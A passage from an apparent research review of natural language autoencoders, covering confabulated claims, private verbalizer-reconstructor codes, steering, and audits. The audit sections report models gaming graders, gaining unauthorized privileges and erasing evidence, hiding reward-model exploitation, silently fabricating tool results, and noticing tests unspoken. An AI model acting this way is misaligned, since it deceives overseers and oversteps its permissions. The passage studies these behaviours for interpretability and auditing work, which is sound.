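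In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code in the marketplace scenes used a slot that the model had not yet reached. The activation could not have contained that slot's value, so the two models were using that part of the sentence to pass along something else. In the slots with codes, 53% to 89% of claims affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% affected an independent reconstructor's output. True claims kept their effect with the independent reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at reading.

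The released NLAs show less sign of this. Denamganaï used reconstructors to compare an NLA's description with several accounts of a conversation, only one of which was true. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA picked out the true account about as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better, closing 12 percentage points more of the gap to a perfect score. That advantage reversed when the true account was reworded, and Denamganaï has not explained why.

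Denamganaï also cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin, who gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the swap lost the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. Private conventions could explain some of this loss, and differences between the models could explain the rest. On present evidence, released NLAs could plausibly have such conventions, but these are probably not the main reason their descriptions contain false claims.

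### Real and invented quotations

Some of the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied copy whole sentences from the input, though copying does not dominate. Many other apparent quotations do not appear in the input. For example, one prompt contains little more than the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of that line correctly mentions a rabbit, the rhyme the model was about to use. But it also quotes a request for help with a poem and the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", neither of which is in the prompt. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that released open NLAs rely heavily on made-up quotations.

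An invented quotation may still help reconstruction. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's lower layers, so a made-up line about snatching a carrot probably produces an activation similar to the one the real line produced in the target. Twelve tokens of real text are enough for an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B, and a good imitation might achieve part of that score. A quotation in a description is therefore better evidence of the source's style and subject than of its wording.

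### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be checked against the source text and labeled each by whether it was true, how specific it was and how closely it related to the text. The researchers consider these labels generally reliable, though some are wrong.

Across the documents, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. The broadest claims about one document, on Korean historical records, state its theme, such as records of the Joseon dynasty. More specific claims name someone or something, such as the historical figure Jungjong, and the most specific give details such as alleged quotes. Most of the false claims across the documents still had some connection to the text.

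The description of the Korean document mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which does not appear in the text. This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, one of the most likely sources for such a document to cite, so the verbalizer may have guessed it from the topic. But Opus 4.6 may also have represented the annals while processing the document, and the claim would then be a useful clue about the activation even though it is false of the text. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

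Repetition is a partial guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims in the final token's description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if invented claims vary from one sample to the next while real content persists. However, themes probably recur more often than details, so repetition may partly reflect how broad a claim is. Words that the verbalizer produces regardless of the activation would also recur, as "book" did in the descriptions of all the secret-word models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested.

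The reconstructor offers another check. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. These invented numbers for the Korean document follow the order they found on average:

| Claim deleted | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty (true) | 0.36 |
| The text cites the Joseon Wangjo Sillok (false but related) | 0.32 |
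| The text includes a soup recipe (false and unrelated) | 0.30 |

Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But the results were noisy for individual texts, so this check can't reliably separate true claims from false ones in a single description.

The false title helps the reconstructor because it correctly mentions Joseon and historical records, and deleting the title removes that information too. To test whether the reconstruction depends on that particular title, one would replace it with the title of another Joseon record and leave everything else unchanged.

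*Train the Model, Not the Reader* applies this kind of replacement to 1,517 specific claims by the Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of the claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

These shares are lower bounds, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to small changes. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the replacement test has the same miss rate, the corrected share would be 7% or 8% instead of 2.1%, still a small minority.

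The details may often be missing from the activation itself. A linear probe on the same activations recovered the general topic about three times as well as it recovered specific facts. The warm start could explain why the verbalizer supplies details anyway, since it trains the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude wrote with access to the source text.

The toy experiments fit this explanation. When the target models were given extra training to keep chosen facts linearly readable in their activations, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The same training only partly worked on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time. So an NLA can still fail to report something that a probe can easily find.

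In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the activations instead of the text, using the features that a sparse autoencoder found in those activations. The descriptions and features generally agreed, but the features are often broader than the descriptions' claims. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description's theme without showing whether the model represented a particular book.

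### How truthfulness changes during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs' descriptions was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Writing quality fell steadily, which is unsurprising because nothing in the reward depends on good prose.

The trend looks worse on open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the source. As training improved reconstruction, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims increased, and so did the number of writing defects. The correlation between reconstruction quality (FVE) and an index combining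 the two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. These quantities all change during training, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

The table gives the percentage of claims that the source contradicted or did not support. It includes Flow-NLA, a modified method that Lek and colleagues propose.

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
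| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

For these percentages, a claim counts as supported only if the source states or entails it, so a correct guess about the next sentence or a correct claim about the model's own processing could count as unsupported. The percentages are therefore not rates of outright falsehood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked only at claims that could be verified from the text, which may partly explain why their trend was flat. The two studies also used different models and judges.

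Denamganaï's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a decline. A judge model rated 21% of an ordinary NLA's claims as plausible after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training. Together, the results give no reason to expect longer training of the current kind to reduce false claims.

Descriptions can be useful despite all this. When Lek and colleagues gave a judge only a description from a released NLA, the judge picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one of their examples, the description would help a reader identify the topic but mislead them about a name. The source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but supplies "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last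 two surnames resemble the right one.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which may not increase when a description includes a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly identifies it as horizontal rules out two of the four. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other vector of length one does better in either case, so the description doesn't increase the reward.

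In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description saying that the activation is horizontal tells the reconstructor that it points right, so the verbalizer gets credit for the statement. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and made fewer unsupported claims on all three models, but more than 60% of its claims were still unsupported. The researchers caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed, and that the new reward does not guarantee truth either.

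### The argument that NLAs identify without explaining

The studies so far mostly concern claims about the input text. Auditors often care more about claims that explain what the model is doing, such as that it is trying to please a grader. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't support these claims at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of an activation is faithful only if the role it assigns to the activation is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.
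2. To reconstruct an activation, a description only has to identify the right vector.
3. A description can identify a vector without stating its role, or while stating the wrong one.
4. If a description includes a claim about the role, the score depends only on where that claim moves the reconstruction. A false claim that moves it to the same place earns the same score.
5. A high score is therefore no evidence that the claimed role is correct.

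In one example, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the vector. If so, deleting the remark about softening bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the vector.

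An intervention could test such a claim, because it could show the claim to be wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If an activation represents Texas as a step toward the answer, then replacing Texas with California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 found that the answer did change this way.

Šekrst and Geld read the deletion study as support for their view. False claims helped reconstruction more when they were close to the subject of the text. This would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and true claims are usually the closest. None of the deleted claims were about the model's reasoning, a limit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out.

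The best evidence comes from experiments that edit a description and observe what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted the old and new versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The edit changed only whether even numbers were good or bad, so it did not insert the desired answer directly. In this case, the words about reward had a matching effect on behavior.

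Šekrst and Geld accept the result but credit the intervention for it, and they rightly note that the reconstruction score would not have revealed the effect. They think the edit shows that the wording points to a state that affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs. However, the result also shows that the reconstructor can translate a claim about the situation into a vector with roughly the effect that the claim's meaning would predict. This would be surprising if such claims carried no information about the activation.

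The fourth step is also weaker for training as a whole than for a single description. As with the restaurant review in the Oslo example, training discourages claims that the verbalizer uses inconsistently, including claims about roles, but it does not discourage claims that are consistently wrong.

The argument therefore shows that a reconstruction score doesn't prove an explanation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat it as proof. It doesn't show that most explanations in NLA descriptions are wrong. To test an explanation, Šekrst and Geld propose editing it and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the explanation. If it changes, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and check whether the resulting behavior fits the explanation. Šekrst and Geld also want descriptions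 to list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and to include the known rate of false claims.

This procedure works only if the explanation predicts a behavior. Šekrst and Geld point out that there is no independent record of whether a production model has hidden goals or an unspoken belief about being tested. Steering can show that a state affects the model's behavior, but several descriptions of that state may predict the same change.

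### Two agents with a language of their own

Denamganaï approaches the same problem through emergent communication, a field that studies how artificial agents develop a language while solving a task together. The field's basic model is a signalling game from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker observes something and sends a message, and a listener acts on it. Both succeed if the action suits what the speaker observed. The message's meaning is just the convention the two have settled on.

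In an NLA, the verbalizer is the speaker and the reconstructor is the listener. They start out with English, but the reward would be the same for any other language that worked as well. To prove this, Denamganaï considers a rule $\sigma$ that exchanges texts one for one, for instance by swapping "train" and "restaurant" wherever they occur. The verbalizer (AV) applies the rule to everything it writes, and the reconstructor (AR) undoes it before reading:

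$$(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{AV})=\text{AR}\circ\text{AV}$$

The two changes offset each other, so the reconstructions and their scores stay the same. But a person would now read about a cancelled restaurant instead of a cancelled train. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly.

The proof concerns what a score can guarantee, not what training is likely to produce. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer close to ordinary English, and exchanging meanings wholesale would take it far from that. Denamganaï also notes that scores and readability might still be correlated among the NLAs that people train in practice.

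Under this framework, descriptions might be good at showing which conversation an activation came from but bad at showing which claims about the conversation are true. During training, the listener rebuilds one activation and never has to tell a true account from a similar false one, which a person overseeing a model often has to do.

Denamganaï tested this with the experiment described earlier, in which a judge model reads a description and picks the true account of a conversation. It used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each true account, a language model wrote up to eight false alternatives by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright".

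The results for Qwen match the prediction. The true account ranked above about 86% of the alternatives when those were accounts of other conversations, compared with about half by chance. It ranked above 61.5% when the alternatives were altered versions of the true account. That figure was 56.3% with a description of the wrong conversation, because the altered accounts are sometimes recognizable as altered. The right description achieved only 12% of the possible improvement from 56.3% to a perfect score.

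Denamganaï ran the same test with other kinds of text in place of the NLA's description. The figures are the share of the gap closed, with the true account in its original wording:

| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% | 26% |
| Logit lens, top 30 tokens | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Activation oracle's answer | not tested | 19% |
| The conversation itself | 99.7% | about 100% |

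None of the three methods does nearly as well as the conversation itself. Comparing the methods with each other is less informative, because the oracle received one generic request and read a layer it had not been trained on, and the logit lens was limited to a raw list of tokens from one layer.

The low scores don't prove that the verbalizer left out details it could have reported, because many altered details of a conversation may not be in the activation in an easily readable form. A linear probe on Qwen's activations closed only 17% of the gap, and 5% when the true account was reworded. This agrees with the probe results in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

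The experiment with hints in multiple-choice questions shows omission more clearly. A probe detected whether a hint had changed the answer even better on Gemma-3-12B than on Qwen, with an AUC of 0.87 on one set of questions. Yet none of the 630 NLA descriptions for Gemma mentioned a hint, and the oracle and the logit lens helped no more than the NLA did. A description can therefore mislead by omission even when all its claims are true, and all three methods have this weakness here.

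### Whether the oracle lens confabulates less

The oracle lens may be less prone to confabulation than an NLA, because its reconstructor is frozen while the oracle learns and its phrases have to add up to the activation. Its developers suspect this but do not present it as a finding.

Freezing the reconstructor blocks one source of error, because the oracle gains little by misusing a phrase whose vector can't change. The toy experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* support this reasoning. False wording lost most of its effect with a reconstructor that had not adapted to it.

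But private conventions don't seem to explain most of the errors in released NLAs. Qwen's descriptions were about as useful to Gemma's reconstructor as to Qwen's own. Freezing the reconstructor can't remove errors that have other causes. A frozen reconstructor also makes mistakes, especially on long or unusual phrases, and reinforcement learning may teach the oracle to exploit those mistakes. Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims without freezing the reconstructor.

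Requiring the phrases to add up to the activation doesn't guarantee that they are true of it either. For example, the Haiku 4.5 readout on buggy code named a TypeError instead of a RuntimeError. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is (5, 1), where the first coordinate stands for what the two error messages share and the second for what distinguishes them. The correct phrase has the vector (5, 1) and the wrong one has (5, −1).

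If the oracle proposes only the wrong phrase, the best weight for that phrase is 24/26, or about 0.92, and the phrase explains 85% of the activation, so the readout would list a false phrase with a high weight and a good score. If the oracle proposes both phrases, the correct one gets a weight of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. Adding up phrases can therefore eliminate a false phrase when the oracle also proposes a better one, but it can't supply the better phrase.

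The existing tests don't measure how often this happens. Gong and colleagues counted how often the oracle lens found a hidden concept, but not how many of its other phrases were false. The Haiku readouts are selected examples, and many of their phrases are fragments without a clear claim.

WorkspaceBench, an evaluation by Camila Blank and colleagues that Denamganaï discusses, covers both NLAs and the oracle lens. It counts a readout as hallucinated if a judge finds at least one wrong claim, and nearly every NLA description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. This measure favors short readouts. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a description with 20 claims would contain an error 88% of the time, but a readout with three claims would contain one only 27% of the time. An oracle lens could therefore score much better by giving shorter readouts,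 even if each of its claims were just as likely to be wrong.

A direct test would have both instruments read the same activations and compare the fraction of their claims that are false. A second experiment could separate the effect of freezing the reconstructor from that of adding up phrases, by training two NLAs that differ only in whether the reconstructor keeps learning during reinforcement learning. If freezing is what matters, the NLA with the frozen reconstructor should make fewer false claims even though it still writes ordinary paragraphs.

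## What the descriptions have shown in tests and audits

An NLA description that gets names and quotations wrong can still give an auditor accurate information about the model. Researchers can measure how often this happens only in cases where they know the answer in advance or can check it later by other means.

### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their three Claude NLAs on five tasks in which a grader must recover a known fact from the descriptions alone. The facts include traits of the user, such as occupation, and whether the model gave a poor answer on purpose. In another task, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the grader should be able to tell which from the description.

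Scores on all the tasks rose during training, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. They also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on every task. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

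Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model can use but can't report, and chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Such facts help a model predict the next word, but developers have little reason to train a chat model to state them. The researchers removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself.

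This is good evidence that descriptions can contain information the model would not have given when asked. It's less clear that an auditor would need them. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could have read the documents instead. The method would be most valuable for auditing the strongest models, where no stronger model is available to do the reading, but these questions are too easy to test it on a model like Opus 4.8.

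Another of their tests concerned silent fabrication. Qwen had to look up a citation, an identifier or the status of something with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the runs in which it made up the missing value without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the made-up passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts were wrongly flagged. However, scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLA designs.

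### Why the model answered as it did

NLAs have done poorly at identifying what caused a behavior, which auditors often want to know. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 questions in which the black square marked the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and asked it again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge used a description of the activation at the last square to tell mistakes caused by the square from ordinary ones. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the design changes described below raised it.

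In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem across a much wider range of behavior. They had an investigating agent look for odd responses to realistic prompts, edit the prompts and measure what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

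Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also call an NLA up to five times, with each call covering up to 32 token positions. The NLA's descriptions did not improve its predictions for either of the two target models, and neither did activation oracles or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool.

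The predictor used the descriptions, and sometimes they helped. In other cases they misled it or left out what mattered, and the two effects canceled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but they almost never connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

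Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do under other circumstances. This is plausible, since a model computes a response to the prompt it has and needn't represent its response to a different one. If they are right, a better NLA would not fix the problem, and auditors would have to run the model on the edited prompt.

### Later changes to the design

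The original NLA reads one layer at one token position, and Bazzani and Mossing found signs that this misses information. For six of the Taboo models, which hint at a secret word without saying it, the NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer's activation than from that of layer 24, the only layer it was trained on.

The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. This version did better than the ordinary NLA on the six secret words and on concepts they had planted at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. Requiring the reconstructor to rebuild several layers brought no clear benefit.

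A second change, attention pooling, adds a summary of everything earlier in the text. It is a weighted average of transformed activations from the preceding positions:

$$z(t)=\sum_{s<t} w_s\,W_V h(s),\qquad w_s\propto \exp\!\big(\tau\cos(h(t),\,W_K h(s))\big)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the layer-24 activation at position $s$, and training sets the matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$ and the number $\tau$. An earlier position gets more weight if its activation, after multiplication by $W_K$, points in nearly the same direction as the current one. The verbalizer receives $z(t)$ as one additional vector, so its input doesn't grow with the length of the text.

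Attention pooling made the NLA better at dating books and had little effect on the other tests. The version that received 12 consecutive activations directly, and copied much of its source text, also improved mainly at dating. Clues to a book's period are probably spread over many words, whereas a secret word may be fully represented at one position.

The third change was meant to reduce false claims. After the usual training, the researchers ran 50 more steps in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it found false. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially, and the only notable drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to planted concepts. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions too vague. For the announcement about the Korean Language Program, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, while the NLA trained with the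 judge from the start mentioned only a "likely university setting".

The judge is instructed to ignore claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state, so these claims are neither rewarded nor penalized. The additional training could therefore make descriptions more accurate about the text without making them more reliable about the model's reasoning.

An NLA with all three changes beat the original on most tests, but not on those about the effect of hints or the age of bloggers. After the first 100 training steps, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and planted concepts but, as described earlier, they got worse on books and mathematical techniques.

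Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make long transcripts less work to read by averaging the activations over a window and describing only the average. This helps more when the information is spread across many positions. Suppose each activation in a window of 16 contains unrelated content of length 1, pointing in independent directions. The average of that content has a length of about 1/4. A signal of length 1 present at all 16 positions keeps its length, so it becomes four times as strong as the unrelated content. If the signal is at only one position, it shrinks to 1/16, which is a quarter as strong as the unrelated content.

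In the tests, wider windows made secret words harder to recover, since they were most readable at the start of the model's reply. For fabrications, though, descriptions improved as the window widened, until it extended past the made-up passage. Training the NLA partly on averaged activations reduced the drop in secret-word recovery.

### Steering a model by editing its description

Researchers can also test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the difference, $\Delta$, between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions and add it to the model's activation $h$ at a single token:

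$$h' = h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the change relative to the activation. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels errors that the reconstructor makes in both. This may be why the method had some success on Opus 4.6, where replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction had failed.

For the couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

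Unlike the template swaps, which exchange two directions fixed in advance, this method accepts any edit anyone can write. However, the couplet is weak evidence about planning. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned the rhyme.

The earlier experiment with rewards for even numbers avoids this problem. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" made odd answers more common without mentioning odd numbers, so the model still had to use the consequences of an answer to choose a different number. The edit also worked at one token in the system prompt, before the user's request. That token was the closing bracket of the tag that contained the reward formula. Every answer was still a number, so the vector had not just disrupted the model.

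Another possible explanation is that the vector made Opus 4.6 disregard the reward formula. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so disregarding it would have had the same effect as believing that even numbers were penalized. The researchers compared their vector with a random one, which controls for general disturbance but not for this. One could test this explanation by changing "rewarded" to a neutral word such as "mentioned". If odd answers became just as common, the idea of a penalty would not explain the effect.

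Small changes to the prompt or tiny numerical differences in how the computation ran could also change whether Opus 4.6 answered with even numbers. The size of the reward in the formula had a large effect. The researchers could not reproduce the behavior through the public version of the model, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment.

### Leads from audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs mostly to suggest explanations, which researchers then check by other methods. The best example is the case of Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to an English message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with an unexpected switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

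In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports the NLA's descriptions because the training data are independent of the NLA, and vague or mistaken descriptions would have been unlikely to lead the researchers to these examples.

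In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

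Later audits used NLAs on behavior that was harder to check. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing cite two more examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. An early version of Mythos Preview gained privileges it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence, which NLA descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. During Opus 4.8's training, researchers used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

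These examples show that NLAs can give investigators useful leads, but they are selected cases with no count of failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often a lead is wrong.

### The audit of a model with a hidden motive

In a controlled audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

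An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and wrote a report. Finding odd habits was not enough to win. The report had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic gives win rates for agents that could not search the training data, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the other conditions compared:

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
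|---|---|---|
| None | under 3% | 12% to 15% |
| Pretraining documents only | a search alone did well | no improvement |
| All training data | worse than with pretraining documents only | better than without an NLA |

Agents did worse with more data because they expected to find the cause in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. When they had only the pretraining documents, they searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, so an NLA was close to a distraction.

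SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. In earlier work, an SAE helped agents win only if its training data included the documents about the invented paper. The NLA's training data did not include those documents, but its descriptions sometimes labeled a habit as a known reward-model bias or named the Oxford study.

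However, the NLA's information about the study could have come from its own weights. Both of its halves started as copies of the model under audit, so they already held what that model had learned. The verbalizer could have recognized a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied the rest from those weights. The researchers interpret the result as drawing out knowledge the model already had. This makes little difference to the auditor, since the knowledge really is in the model, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained it. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations, because any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

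The result also depended on reading the right layer. An agent needed descriptions that mentioned reward models, and NLAs at the usual depth did not produce them. The researchers used a layer just below the middle because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there and none in later layers. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have known which layer to choose.

Even under these favorable conditions, agents with an NLA but no training data failed at least 85% of the time. They also didn't find significantly more of the model's habits than agents without an NLA. The NLA mainly helped them connect a habit they had already found to its cause.

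### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it might be in a test, but a model may also register that possibility without writing about it. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but one description of its activations contained "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

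Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this across many transcripts by picking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one. A grader read the description for each token, and the transcript counted as "aware" if any description referred to a test or benchmark. The grader agreed with human ratings on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed too. They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic, it reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts,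 both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Next they steered the model with a vector made from prompts that did or did not state that it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same for all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

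Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but it is harder to establish that this state is a belief about being tested. The grader counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question", which name a well-known benchmark. A model can recognize a benchmark's style without concluding that it is being tested, and rewriting the prompt removes both the style and any reason for suspicion. The steering experiment doesn't rely on the prompt's style, but the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have been describing the vector itself.

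The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is the share of transcripts with at least one flagged description. It would rise if the researchers read more tokens, since each additional description is another chance for a flag. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A single percentage means little by itself, but comparing two sets of transcripts is reasonable if the procedure is the same for both.

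The blackmail test shows that the measure can also be too low. This was the only evaluation in which the model mentioned its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA measure was lower than the rate of those mentions. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. If 1% of the tokens revealed the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But sampling doesn't explain why, as the researchers found, even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test.

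A simpler method is to ask the model afterward whether it thought the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question gives the model a chance to notice clues it missed while responding, and that a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that other methods, such as linear probes, might measure the same thing.

### Fine-tuned copies and differences between models

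Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version of a model would take a lot of compute. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark and the University of Turin, tested whether the released NLAs also work on these versions. They used 20 Taboo models for each of the four original models.

The table shows the average change in FVE and how far fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts about the secret word. A shift of 1 would mean they moved about as far as activations for different neutral prompts typically differ from the average.

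| Original model | Shift on prompts about the secret | FVE change on those prompts | FVE change on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

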